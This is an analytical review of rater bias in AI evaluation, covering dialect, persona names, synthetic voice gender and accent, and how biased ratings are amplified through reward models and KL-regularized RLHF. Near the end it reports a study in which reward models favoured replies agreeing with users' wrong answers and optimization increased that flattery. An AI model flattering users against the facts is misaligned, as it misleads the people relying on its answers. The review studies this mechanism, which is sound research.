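Standard language ideology is the belief that one variety of a language is inherently more correct than the others. Schools and employers teach it to everyone, including people who speak the other varieties. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, argues that raters also learn it through RLHF. Companies typically tell them to reward correctness and consistency, and raters come to accept an idea of good language that excludes their own variety. On this view, a penalty for AAE is still bias when AAE speakers impose it.

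Ugwuanyi's main example is the word "delve". When people noticed that ChatGPT used it often, some commentators blamed Nigerian annotators, and the investor Paul Graham wrote that the word in an email was a sign of ChatGPT. Yet in a large collection of news writing, "delve into" was most common in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and Nigeria was not near the top. People had imagined a speaker on little evidence and thought less of the writing as a result. Raters could do the same with an answer that has no name or obvious dialect.

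Habit is another reason for this position. Some participants preferred the standard assistant because it sounded like a normal AI, but AI sounds that way because developers made it so. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open-weight models favour standard English even when the user writes in AAE. If people rate the familiar style higher and companies train on those ratings, models will keep using that style and people will stay used to it.

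The argument's weakness is that it can explain away almost any testimony. If AAE speakers' dislike of an AAE chatbot counts as absorbed prejudice, it is hard to imagine what they could say that would count as a real preference. A developer who acted on this view would be telling Black users that they ought to enjoy a chatbot that imitates them.

### The case for calling it a fair judgment

The imitation may be bad. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) compared text from three models with interviews and tweets by AAE speakers and found that the models reproduced stereotypes about African Americans. In one video from the experiment by Basoah and colleagues, the phrase "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be..." introduced the colour of a watch. The AAE "be" normally describes something habitual, so it looks out of place there,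 and a speaker who called the phrase unnatural would be right about the grammar.

People can also respect a way of speaking without wanting it from a machine. For *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked native linguists about nine national varieties of English, including Irish, Nigerian and standard American, but not AAE. The linguists judged how common each grammatical feature was among speakers and, separately, whether an AI model should use it. For some varieties, they thought models should avoid up to 90 percent of the features in a standard linguistic database, though this figure is hard to interpret because the database includes outdated features. They all agreed that people often say "like" as in "I am, like, really tired", and that a model shouldn't. This included the judges of standard American English, who presumably weren't prejudiced against that variety.

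One of Meta's AI profiles on its social networks, Liv, called itself a "proud Black queer momma of two". *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liv talked about celebrating Kwanzaa and about her mother's collard greens and fried chicken. Critics called Liv a caricature, and Meta shut the profiles down after they went viral in 2025.

Wang and colleagues then interviewed 12 people who use AI companions and had them try two chatbots. Participants chose the companion's race, which both chatbots displayed on screen. One chatbot had instructions to bring up its race in conversation, and the other had instructions never to claim or imply one. Only one participant preferred the first, and the vast majority preferred the second. Some even thought the second was better at playing the chosen race, despite its instructions. Twelve interviews can't establish how common this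 reaction is, but these people seemed to mind the chatbot performing a race rather than the Black or Asian label itself.

### Turning the dialect up and down

If exaggeration is the problem, light dialect should get better ratings than heavy dialect. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) tested this with university students who regularly use AAE. Three language models translated the chatbot's lines in 100 existing conversations into light, medium and heavy AAE, keeping the content the same. The chatbot played a doctor, teacher or similar role. Twelve students then rated the written versions on five-point scales.

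Heavy dialect scored worst. It differed from the milder versions mainly in its many respellings to imitate pronunciation, which the researchers think made it seem exaggerated and offensive. The students also noticed that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the instructions had described a middle-aged woman. Standard English scored best on every measure of how well the chatbot served its user, with especially large leads in trustworthiness and suitability for the role. Even light dialect scored lower than standard English, so exaggeration can't be the only reason for dialect's lower ratings.

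The results were different for the spoken versions of the chatbot, which eight students heard in a synthetic African American voice or a standard American one. When the African American voice used standard wording, students rated it higher than the standard voice, including on suitability for the role and on how much they wanted to talk to it. When it used light AAE, they still rated it higher on warmth, similarity to themselves and willingness to engage.

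This is evidence against the idea that the students disliked a Black-sounding assistant. It is weaker evidence against standard language ideology as an explanation, because the most popular combination was a Black voice speaking standard English, which someone who had absorbed that ideology might prefer. Speech may also suit AAE better than writing, since a voice can convey the accent without odd spellings. There were only eight listeners, and they were judging other people's conversations, so none of these explanations is secure.

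### When a lower score is bias

Whether a lower rating for dialect counts as bias depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If a company asks whether a suggestion is likely to be correct, a penalty for dialect is an error whatever the rater's motive, because saying "fa sho" doesn't affect whether an assistant is right about the colour of a watch. AAE speakers' lower trust would then be bias, except for any part of it that came from the weaker expressions of confidence. If the company asks whether people want an assistant to talk to them in AAE, dislike is a legitimate answer, even to a perfect imitation, because people are entitled to object to a company's product sounding like their family.

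An overall thumbs up or a choice between two answers combines these questions, so a reward model trained on it can't distinguish a rater who felt mocked from one who thinks AAE is bad English. An auditor can separate the two better by having AAE speakers write some of the answers, then telling half the raters that a person wrote them and the other half that an AI did. If raters mark these answers down only when told an AI wrote them, that would suggest they object to machines using the dialect. If they mark them down under both labels, and by more than they do equally casual standard English, they probably object to the dialect itself.

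Even a fair judgment can cause harm if a company applies it to everyone. In the experiment by Basoah and colleagues, three in ten AAE speakers preferred the AAE assistant, and about half of the queer slang group preferred the queer slang assistant. A single reward model trained on the AAE speakers' choices would learn to give AAE answers lower scores for all users, including those who had asked for AAE.

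## The same words spoken in different AI voices

Changing an assistant's voice can make the same words seem to come from a different person, whereas changing its written dialect also changes the words. Linguists have used the matched-guise method to study how listeners react to such changes in voice since the 1960s. *Methods for exploring the social consequences of listening*, a dissertation chapter, traces the method to the psychologist Wallace Lambert and his colleagues, who used it to study attitudes to French and English in Canada. A bilingual speaker made recordings in both languages, and listeners who thought they were hearing different people judged each one's intelligence, kindness and other traits. Since both voices belonged to one person, a lower intelligence rating in French could hardly be explained by the French speaker having a duller voice.

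An AI company can run a similar test without an actor by using speech software, which can read any answer aloud in dozens of voices. However, those voices usually differ in more than gender or accent.

### One caller, three dialects

The matched-guise method also works outside the laboratory. For *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification*, Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999) tested landlords advertising apartments around San Francisco. Baugh, who grew up in Philadelphia and Los Angeles, could speak African American English, Chicano English and standard American English. He phoned each landlord three times, once in each dialect, in random order and at least half an hour apart. He opened every call with the same sentence, and the researchers counted how often he got an appointment to view the apartment.

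| Area | White share of population | African American English | Chicano English | Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 79.3% | 61.9% | 57.6% |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 72.0% | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 63.5% | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 48.3% | 31.9% | 63.1% |
| Woodside | 94.7% | 28.7% | 21.8% | 70.1% |

Weighted by the number of calls in each area, the appointment rate was about 60 percent for African American English and 67 percent for standard English. The average gap was modest, but African American English had a 41-point disadvantage in Woodside and a 22-point advantage in East Palo Alto. As with gender in the American hiring audit, the result depended heavily on who was responding.

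Baugh knew which dialect he was using and what the study was about, so he may have been more persuasive in one guise than another. The travel agency avoided this problem by hiding the displayed name from its agents. Baugh might also have exaggerated the dialects. To check this, the researchers played recordings of him and 20 other speakers to 421 Stanford students, who chose each speaker's gender and ethnicity from six combinations. The students identified even his least convincing guise correctly more than 80% of the time. The guises were therefore recognizable, but Baugh may not have been equally polite or confident in all of them. Wright and McGowan (2017), in *Voice discrimination in the housing market*, announced a replication with more cities and speakers, partly to address such concerns.

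Calls from one man also can't show how landlords treat women. In *Use of black English and racial discrimination in urban housing markets*, Massey and Lundy used male and female callers in Philadelphia in 1999, who spoke white middle-class English, Black-accented English or Black vernacular English. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *prof looks at housing access* (2001), women had less access to housing than men, and poor Black women had the least. Using several callers made it possible to study gender, but lost the main strength of the matched-guise method because the callers differed as individuals.

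### Hearing a person in a synthetic voice

Many people see a text chatbot as genderless but readily hear a gender in a synthetic voice. For *The Sound of Silencing*, Ross, Markl and colleagues (2026) prompted a popular ElevenLabs speech system for 30 voices that sounded "competent", "kind", "polite" and so on, without mentioning gender or race. Sixty listeners each heard ten clips of about a second and described the speakers. They wrote in their own answer in only 1.5 percent of cases.

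The list of options might have prompted these answers, as with ChatGPT's gender, but Ross and colleagues had first asked 15 people to describe the voices in their own words. Of their 150 descriptions, 119 mentioned sex or gender, 88 accent or place of origin, and 33 race or ethnicity.

Listeners mostly heard 26 of the 30 voices as male, including all 15 from prompts about competence and status. All three "kind" voices sounded like women, and all three "educated" voices sounded British. Speech audits have no neutral baseline like the unnamed assistant that text audits can compare with Emily, because even a voice designed without a gender will usually seem to have one.

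### How much one voice differs from another

Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, provide the best measurement of how much the choice of voice matters. They had six commercial speech systems, including those of OpenAI, Google and ElevenLabs, read aloud 120 short replies that actors had improvised while playing customer-service representatives. They used eight voices from each system, half of them female.

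In the first study, listeners heard what the customer said, then the same reply spoken by two different systems. One group chose the agent that sounded more like a real person, and another chose the one they would rather talk to. The 455 listeners made 13,649 judgments. The researchers passed all the audio through a simulated phone line and equalized its loudness so that differences in recording quality mattered less.

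To analyse the choices, they extended the Bradley–Terry model:

logit P(first clip chosen) = α + η(first) − η(second)

η = β(system) + u(voice) + w(clip) + g(listener, system)

Here α is any tendency to choose whichever clip comes first, including each listener's own tendency. A clip's strength, η, has four parts: β is the speech system's general appeal, u is how much better or worse a particular voice is than the system's average, w is how well or badly one reading happened to come out, and g is a listener's own liking for a system. The model treats the values of u as draws from a bell curve and estimates its standard deviation. Like the calculation that separated real differences between employers from noise, this avoids mistaking a few lucky wins for a better voice.

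On the question of whom listeners would prefer to talk to, the standard deviation between voices of the same system was 0.73 times the standard deviation between systems (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.93). For sounding human, the ratio was 0.82. Suppose a tester picks two systems at random and one random voice from each. If both kinds of variation follow bell curves, a ratio of 0.73 means the choice of voices would reverse the true order of the systems about one time in five.

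That calculation assumes that voices vary equally within every system, but they didn't. For how human the voices sounded, the standard deviation between voices was 0.84 logits for Deepgram and almost zero for Google. The estimate of the spread between systems also uses data from only six systems.

The ratio is weak evidence about gender preferences, because the researchers gave the lines of 80 of the 97 actors to voices of the actor's own sex. Most pairs therefore had two female clips or two male clips, and any general preference for one gender would largely have cancelled out. The 0.73 mostly reflects differences between voices of the same sex, and a preference for male or female voices could add to it.

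Some of those differences were in delivery rather than in who seemed to be speaking. Listeners tended to choose faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses. They also favoured more variation in pitch when choosing whom to talk to. If people preferred Emily's voice to Michael's, an auditor would need to check whether Emily simply spoke faster.

Listeners' choices also depended on whether they were asked which voice sounded more human or which they wanted to talk to. Rime's system had a 68 percent chance of beating an average system on the first question but only 49 percent on the second, while Google's rose from 33 to 49 percent. In a second study, which compared the systems with the original actors, listeners chose the synthetic voice as more human 19 percent of the time and as the better one to talk to 36 percent of the time. Asking which voice sounds more human is therefore a poor substitute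 for asking which assistant people like.

### Matching voices by gender

Organizations that rank voice assistants have to keep the choice of voice from distorting their rankings. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI data company Scale does this. People use Scale's chat platform for their everyday conversations. On fewer than 5 percent of spoken prompts, the platform produces answers from two models and asks the user to vote. In the speech-to-speech ranking, users must listen to at least three seconds of each answer before they can vote.

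A user could recognize their usual assistant by its voice, so the platform gives the assistant a different voice for the comparison. It also pairs only voices of the same gender, because gender "can influence preference independently of model quality". Scale doesn't report how large that influence is.

A small addition to the Bradley–Terry model shows what the rule achieves:

logit P(A beats B) = q_A − q_B + δ(f_A − f_B)

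Here q is the quality of each model's answer, f is 1 for a female voice and 0 for a male voice, and δ is the bonus or penalty that listeners give a female voice. When both voices have the same gender, f_A − f_B is zero and δ disappears, so a company can't improve its ranking by offering more voices of the gender that listeners favour.

But nobody can estimate δ from such votes, no matter how many are collected. If listeners penalized female voices as heavily as the travel agency's customers penalized female names, the results would look the same as if they had no preference.

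Same-gender votes can still reveal whether a voice's gender affects how listeners judge the content of an answer. Suppose one model is blunt and another is cautious, and listeners dislike bluntness only from women. The blunt model would then win less often when both voices are female than when both are male. Scale's published scores would hide this because they combine all of a model's voices into one number, though the company does analyse individual voices for the models' developers. Even a clear difference would need checking, because the blunt model's female voices might simply be worse.

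The post on Voice Showdown describes a rule for gender but none for accent, so raters could be comparing a British male voice with an American one, and any preference for either accent would affect the models' scores.

Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark* is stricter. It uses one female and one male voice from each speech system, all with American accents. For each comparison, it picks a gender at random, and both systems use their voice of that gender. Listeners choose the clip that sounds more human. This design rules out gender and broad accent differences as explanations for a system's win, but it doesn't measure how much either one biases listeners. Each system's score also depends on just two voices, which is risky if voices vary as much as Girard and colleagues found.

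### Randomizing instead

A company that wants to measure gender bias has to compare voices of different genders. It could keep the voices' gender matched in most comparisons and use a coin toss in a small share of them to decide which model gets the female voice. Each model would then have the female voice about half the time, so differences in quality between the models would cancel out and the female voices' win rate could be used to estimate δ.

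Voice Showdown already adjusts its ranking for some other influences. It varies which answer plays first, estimates the slight advantage of playing first, and corrects for it. It also produces a version of the ranking adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. It could add gender to the same model if some of its pairs mixed male and female voices.

About 800 mixed votes would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a bias that shifts an even split to 55 to 45, if random variation in the votes were the only source of error. But the choice of voices also introduces error. If a company tests one female and one male voice, listeners may prefer the male one because it is clearer or livelier, and collecting more votes would only make the estimate of that preference more precise.

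With K voices of each gender, and a standard deviation of s logits between voices of the same gender, this adds a standard error of:

s × √(2 / K)

Suppose s is 0.3. With one voice per gender, the standard error is 0.42 logits, about twice a bias of 0.2. With four voices per gender it is 0.21, and with 24 it is about 0.09. Only with 24 could the company reliably tell a bias of 0.2 from an unlucky selection of voices. Hiring researchers use many names per group for the same reason, but voices probably need it more because, unlike names, they also differ in speed, pitch and recording quality.

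### What experiments on voice gender have found

*Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (Mahmood and Huang, 2023) analysed the reactions of 40 people who ordered shopping through a mock smart speaker. A hidden experimenter chose its replies from a prepared script. Each participant used six assistants, one for each combination of voice (feminine, masculine or ambiguous) and response to a mistake (an apology or an offer of a $10 credit). The assistants' mistakes were to confuse words that sound alike, such as "flour" and "flower".

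The voice's gender had no significant effect on satisfaction with how the assistant handled its mistake, whereas the credit significantly raised satisfaction, from 4.22 to 4.47 out of 5. People rated the feminine voice as slightly more competent than the masculine one (4.00 against 3.83, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation). The researchers had predicted the opposite, based on the stereotype that men are more competent.

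The study used only one voice of each gender, and the two came from different websites. Participants also rated the feminine voice as more human-like (3.36 against 2.96), so its higher competence rating may have come from better speech software. The ambiguous voice was a masculine voice with its pitch raised, and participants still placed it well towards the masculine end of the scale.

The paper's best-known result, that men preferred apologetic feminine assistants, comes from counts of smiles, nods, frowns and similar reactions rather than from ratings. Men averaged 1.47 of these reactions when a feminine voice apologized and 0.61 when a masculine voice did. Because frowns were included, the count measures how much people reacted, not how much they liked what they heard. The assistants also followed fixed scripts, so people may react differently to today's more fluent ones.

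Large collections of speech ratings cover many voices, but the voices usually don't speak the same text. *MOS-Bias* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 39,000 ratings of speech quality on a five-point scale. Both male and female listeners rated female voices 0.14 points higher than male ones, a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations. The clips came from many speech systems and weren't matched by text, so the gap may exist only because the better systems had more female voices. Male listeners also gave scores about 0.10 points higher than female listeners did, whatever the speaker's gender.

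These results don't support a general penalty for female voices. But the first study used too few voices to measure such a penalty, the second didn't match its voices, and neither asked people to judge the content of a full answer.

### Accents and the question listeners are asked

Accent has a larger measured effect than gender in these studies, partly because it is harder to separate from other features of speech. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (Onda, Fukayama and colleagues, 2026) is based on 15,360 ratings from 320 native speakers of English or Japanese. Listeners heard English sentences read aloud by 20 Japanese learners and four Americans. Some clips had passed through speech-synthesis software, while others were only cleaned-up recordings. The table gives average scores out of 5 for the cleaned-up recordings.

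| Listeners | Question | American accent | Japanese accent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | How natural does it sound? | 4.28 | 2.75 | 1.53 |
| English speakers | How human-like does it sound? | 3.95 | 2.89 | 1.06 |
| Japanese speakers | How natural does it sound? | 4.23 | 3.33 | 0.90 |
| Japanese speakers | How human-like does it sound? | 4.00 | 3.65 | 0.35 |

All of these recordings came from humans, so it is a mistake to mark an accented speaker down for not sounding human, though a listener may reasonably call a learner's English less natural. The gap fell from 1.53 points to 0.35 with more precise wording and listeners who knew the accent. Accent may not explain all of the remaining gap, because the speakers were different people and the learners varied in how well they spoke English. The automatic judges in this study also favoured the American speakers, and developers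 use automatic speech-quality scores as rewards in training.

Listeners also favored their own accent in a broader test, *CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026), in which 25 people, 19 of them American, rated speech in ten English accents. They gave voices with their own accent an average of 3.62 out of 5 for naturalness and other voices 3.49. The paper reports no such bias for recordings of real people because the difference there wasn't statistically significant, but the gap was 0.12 points, almost the same as the 0.13 overall. Real recordings made up a small fraction of the clips, so the data are too sparse to conclude that the bias affects only synthetic speech.

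An accented AI voice may also score badly because the software reproduces the accent poorly. Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *It's not a representation of me*, compared African, American, Australian, British and Indian voices from two commercial services and found that their quality differed by accent. Each of the 250 listeners in the main comparison heard only voices with their own accent. A company that finds lower ratings for its Nigerian voice should therefore ask Nigerian listeners whether the voice sounds right before blaming prejudice.

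### Accents in a conversation with AI

In *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning*, Ravi, Stevens and colleagues (2026) varied the accent of an assistant called Phoenix. This is closer to rating an assistant's answers than judging whether a sentence sounds natural. They put 33 teachers into groups of three, which worked with Phoenix on tasks such as choosing what to save from a sinking ship. Phoenix had a British, Indian or African American voice, and the researchers didn't tell the language model which one, so it couldn't adapt its answers to the accent.

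The teachers' ratings of Phoenix's proficiency, manners and personality didn't differ significantly between conditions, but their drawings did. Nine of the ten teachers who heard the British voice drew a machine, while 12 of the 17 who heard the other two drew a person.

The experiment is too small to show that accent leaves ratings unchanged. Only 31 teachers completed the survey, and because of a technical fault, two of the four groups assigned the African American voice got only text. The groups also differed in more than accent. Most teachers heard the Indian voice as male, while the British one more often seemed female, and a different researcher ran the sessions for each accent. Members of a group could also influence one another. Still, the drawings suggest that the way people imagine an assistant can change without their ratings showing it.

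The user's voice can matter too. In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026) used voice cloning to produce 40 questions in six accents, with one male and one female voice for each accent. They gave the 480 recordings to three AI models that process speech directly. One model's answers were closer in meaning to the question when the speaker was a woman with an Eastern European accent (a similarity score of 0.77) than when it was a man with that accent (0.65). The share of low-quality answers ranged from 15 to 33 percent across combinations of accent and gender, but those differences weren't statistically significant. Because each combination had only one voice, the models may have been reacting to individual speakers rather than to their accent or gender.

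The researchers then had 24 people speak selected questions aloud and hear stored answers. Software sometimes converted the question into someone else's voice first. Another 19 people only listened to recorded conversations. When the answers were harmless, people whose voices had been converted rated them nearly half a point higher out of 5 for acceptability and trust than the listeners did. The samples were small, and taking part differs from listening in many ways. Still, paid raters who judge recordings may not score answers as users do in live conversations, so an auditor would have to test both groups.

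## What a biased rating does to a reward model

The experiments on names, dialects and voices measure bias only in the ratings. A developer also needs to know what happens when many slightly biased ratings become training data. Some biases cancel out before they reach the assistant, and others grow. A simple equation for how a rater judges an answer is enough to work out which biases cancel and which grow. The results are calculated from this equation rather than measured, and most of the bias sizes in the examples are invented.

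### One equation for a rater

Suppose a rater's impression of an answer is:

perceived score = q + b·p + c·p·f + noise

Here q is the answer's quality, and p is 1 if the answer appears under a female persona and 0 if under a male one. The main effect, b, is a fixed bonus or penalty for the female persona. The interaction, c, is an extra bonus or penalty that applies only when an answer under the female persona has some feature f, such as assertiveness. Scores are in logits. If the noise has the form that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ of answer 1's score minus answer 2's, both before noise.

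When both answers appear under the name Emily, that gap is:

(q₁ + b + c·f₁) − (q₂ + b + c·f₂) = q₁ − q₂ + c(f₁ − f₂)

The main effect cancels, as it did when both voices had the same gender, but the interaction remains. Suppose two answers are equally good, one assertive (f = 1) and one tentative (f = 0), and c is −0.4. Half of raters pick the assertive answer when the assistant is named Michael, but only 40 percent do when it is named Emily.

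When answer 1 appears under Emily and answer 2 under Michael, the gap becomes:

q₁ − q₂ + b + c·f₁

Now b remains, and if it is 0.2 logits and the two answers are identical and not assertive, raters choose Emily's 55 percent of the time. Leaderboards usually report such advantages in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One logit is therefore 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points, and 0.2 logits is about 35 points.

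If a model always speaks in the same voice, those 35 points will count as part of the model's quality on a leaderboard. The same gap separated GPT-4o Audio, tied for first place, from Grok Voice, tied for third, in the speech ranking that Gosai and colleagues published in March 2026. Their ranking avoids this problem because they matched voices by gender. The advantage of being played first had a coefficient of 0.05, so a gender bias of 0.2 would be four times as large.

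Assigning the names at random also works, because the bias then helps each model about equally often. If the true gap between two answers is 0.80, random names would shrink the estimated gap only to about 0.79.

With single-answer ratings, no terms cancel, so the chance of a thumbs up is σ(q + b·p + c·p·f − t), where t is the rater's threshold.

Ratings may be noisier for one persona than for another, a possibility that Heckman's objection to hiring audits suggests and the equation leaves out. If raters read Emily's answers less carefully, their ratings of her answers are noisier and depend less on quality. With 25 percent more noise, a gap of 0.80 between two of Emily's answers has the same effect as a gap of 0.64 would at the original noise level, and raters pick the better answer 65 percent of the time instead of 69 percent. Comparing answers under the same name doesn't remove this effect,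 and a reward model that is given the name would learn a smaller difference between Emily's good and bad answers.

### When a fixed bonus does no harm

Even a bonus that reaches the reward model may not affect the assistant. Developers often train an assistant to earn high scores while staying close to the model they started with. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, which is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The training objective is:

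maximize E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the reward model's score, π is the assistant in training and π_ref is the starting model. The KL coefficient, λ, sets how much a given departure from the starting model costs. The best possible assistant under this objective has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/λ). Z(x) then rescales the results so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1.

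A bonus b(x) that depends only on the prompt multiplies both Z(x) and the weight of every answer to that prompt by exp(b(x)/λ), so the factor cancels. For example, if the starting model is equally likely to give two answers that score 1.3 and 0.5, and λ is 0.5, the trained model gives the better answer 83 percent of the time. If raters' dislike of Emily lowers both scores by 0.2, to 1.1 and 0.3, the trained model still gives the better answer 83 percent of the time.

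Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state this as a general result in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and show that equivalent functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best assistant. Their method, which trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on the same cancellation.

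An assistant's name often appears in the developer's instructions, which are part of the prompt. If the reward model's input includes those instructions and it learns to score everything from an assistant named Emily 0.2 lower, the penalty won't change how Emily writes. So a gap in average ratings between two named assistants doesn't by itself show that a company's training has gone wrong.

The bias cancels only if it adds the same amount to every answer's reward, which may not happen if the reward is a probability. Meta's heart model, for example, estimated the chance that a message would get a heart. Suppose a developer uses such a probability as the reward, and two answers would get hearts 2 times and 1 time in a thousand. A penalty of 0.2 logits for the assistant's name lowers those rates to about 1.64 and 0.82 per thousand. The gap between the answers shrinks by 18 percent, so training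 favours the better answer less strongly under that name. Using the logit of the probability as the reward would avoid this.

### When a fixed bonus does harm

The bonus matters when the assistant can choose the persona cue. It chooses dialect and tone as it writes, but a name in the instructions is already fixed. Suppose the starting model replies in African American English (AAE) to 30 percent of prompts written in AAE, and raters penalize those replies by 0.2. With λ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of such a reply by exp(−2), or 0.14, and the share falls to about 5 percent. In the experiment by Basoah and colleagues, AAE speakers preferred the standard assistant by 0.84 logits. If that figure carried over to whole answers, AAE would almost disappear from the replies.

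Interactions do harm even when the name is fixed, because they change which answer scores highest under that name. For example, suppose two assistants, Michael and Emily, start from the same model, which is assertive half the time, and the earlier penalty of 0.4 applies to assertive answers under a female name. If the reward model can see the name, training with λ at 0.1 leaves Michael assertive 50 percent of the time and Emily about 2 percent. Users might conclude from this difference that Emily is less sure of her facts.

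If the reward model isn't given the name, it learns an average of the two reactions. With half the comparisons under each name, the penalty for assertiveness is about 0.2. Raters' dislike of assertive women would then make both assistants, including Michael, assertive only 12 percent of the time.

A third harm arises when a developer compares scores across prompts. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) mentions training methods that keep only high-scoring answers and have the model imitate them. A penalty that depends only on the prompt has no effect if the developer keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, but it does if the developer pools all the prompts and keeps the top tenth of the answers. Suppose half the answers come from each persona, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and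 Emily's are all 0.2 too low. Emily's answers then make up 41 percent of those kept, or 37 percent if the developer keeps only the top hundredth.

The same problem affects product decisions. A company that tries the names Emily and Michael on the same model and launches whichever gets the higher average score would choose Michael, though the answers are identical. If it tests a new model under a new voice, the difference in scores reflects both changes.

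### A persona that the reward model can't see

A company may show a name or play a voice in the app but store only the text of the conversation for training. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but isn't given to the reward model. A reward model can still learn a bias about a hidden persona if the persona is correlated with something in the text.

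Suppose raters penalize female personas by 0.2 and are otherwise indifferent between warm answers and equally good answers that aren't warm. Suppose also that female personas supply 70 percent of the warm answers and 30 percent of the others. This isn't far-fetched, since the models that Fadaei and colleagues told to act feminine used words like "sweetie" and "aww". The average penalties are then:

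- Warm answers: 0.70 × (−0.2) = −0.14
- Other answers: 0.30 × (−0.2) = −0.06

Warm answers get lower ratings, so the reward model learns to give them about 0.08 less reward. It cannot learn that the raters were reacting to the speaker, so it penalizes warmth from any assistant, including a male one or one with no name.

Averaging the penalties like this is a linear approximation, because the reward model really fits the average of the raters' choices, not the average of their scores. For a small bias it makes no practical difference. If the personas in each comparison are independent, a warm answer from a female persona meets another kind of answer from a male one 49 percent of the time, and the reverse happens 9 percent of the time. In the remaining 42 percent, the personas match and b cancels. Warm answers therefore win:

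0.49 × σ(−0.2) + 0.09 × σ(0.2) + 0.42 × 0.5 = 48.0 percent

That is a gap of −0.0798. With a much larger penalty of 2 logits, the approximation would give −0.80 instead of the correct −0.63.

Showing both answers in every comparison under the same name would prevent the problem, because b would cancel and warmth would not be penalized, however strongly it correlates with female personas. In single-answer ratings, b does not cancel. With thumbs ratings, the gap would again be about 0.08, whether the usual approval rate was 50 or 80 percent.

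### When raters disagree about a persona

The rater's identity is a kind of hidden context, because it usually isn't an input to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, the average chance that an answer beats the alternatives. A model trained to predict numerical scores instead learns the average score. The two methods can rank the same answers differently if a minority of raters has much stronger preferences than the majority.

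Suppose 70 percent of AAE speakers slightly prefer a standard English answer, by 0.2 points, and the other 30 percent strongly prefer an AAE version, by 1.0. On average, the AAE version scores 0.16 points higher. But if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, the standard version wins 70 percent of comparisons. A company would therefore train its assistant towards AAE if it collected scores, but towards standard English if it collected comparisons.

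The reversal depends on how consistently people choose. Someone with a slight preference will often pick the other answer, and with as much noise as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the AAE version would win 53 percent of these comparisons. But the example shows why the seven-to-three preference in the experiment by Basoah and colleagues doesn't establish which version would serve AAE speakers better on average. Their participants said which assistant they preferred, and a count of those choices doesn't measure how strong each preference was.

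### How training enlarges a small gap

A gap of 0.08 hardly affects raters' choices, turning an even split into 48 to 52, but it can have a much larger effect after training. Under the formula for the best assistant, the gap multiplies the odds of a warm answer by exp(gap / λ). With a gap of −0.08 and λ at 0.1, that factor is exp(−0.8), or 0.45, so the share of warm answers falls from 50 percent to 31 percent. If raters had favoured female personas by the same amount, the share would have risen to 69 percent.

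| KL coefficient λ | Warm answers after training, from 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 0.03% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general rule. For any behaviour, the change that training causes depends on how strongly that behaviour goes with high reward among the starting model's answers. When training pressure is weak, the change is approximately:

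change in share ≈ share × (1 − share) × gap / λ

For warm answers this gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.08) / 0.1, a fall of 20 points, close to the exact fall of 19. Under this rule, the size of the fall also depends on the starting share. If 98 percent of the starting model's answers are warm, the same penalty leaves about 96 percent warm, because there are few other answers for training to favour.

Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on flattery. For factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The team then had a model write several new replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies to choose from increased, the chosen reply agreed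 with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. This is good evidence that optimization amplifies whatever the reward model favours, though the study did not test whether reward models favour any persona.

### How realistic is 31 percent?

The result depends heavily on λ, which has no standard value. According to *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on RLHF, the first team to apply the method to language models continually adjusted the coefficient to keep the KL divergence near a target. Developers later moved to small fixed values, such as 0.05 in one current open-source toolkit, and many recipes for training models to reason or use tools now omit the KL penalty.

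GX-Chen and colleagues describe a λ of 0.001 as common. They calculate that, at this value, an answer with 0.1 more reward than an alternative that was equally likely before training ends up more than 10^43 times as likely. No real assistant behaves like that, because training stops long before it reaches the theoretical optimum. These coefficients also can't be used directly in the table, because multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten, and developers don't always measure reward in logits of human preference.

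A better guide is how far training actually raises the reward. Suppose the scores of the starting model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the curve for warm answers is the same except for the gap. The best assistant's average score is then higher by s²/λ, which means that:

change in the log-odds of warmth = gap × (rise in average score) / s²

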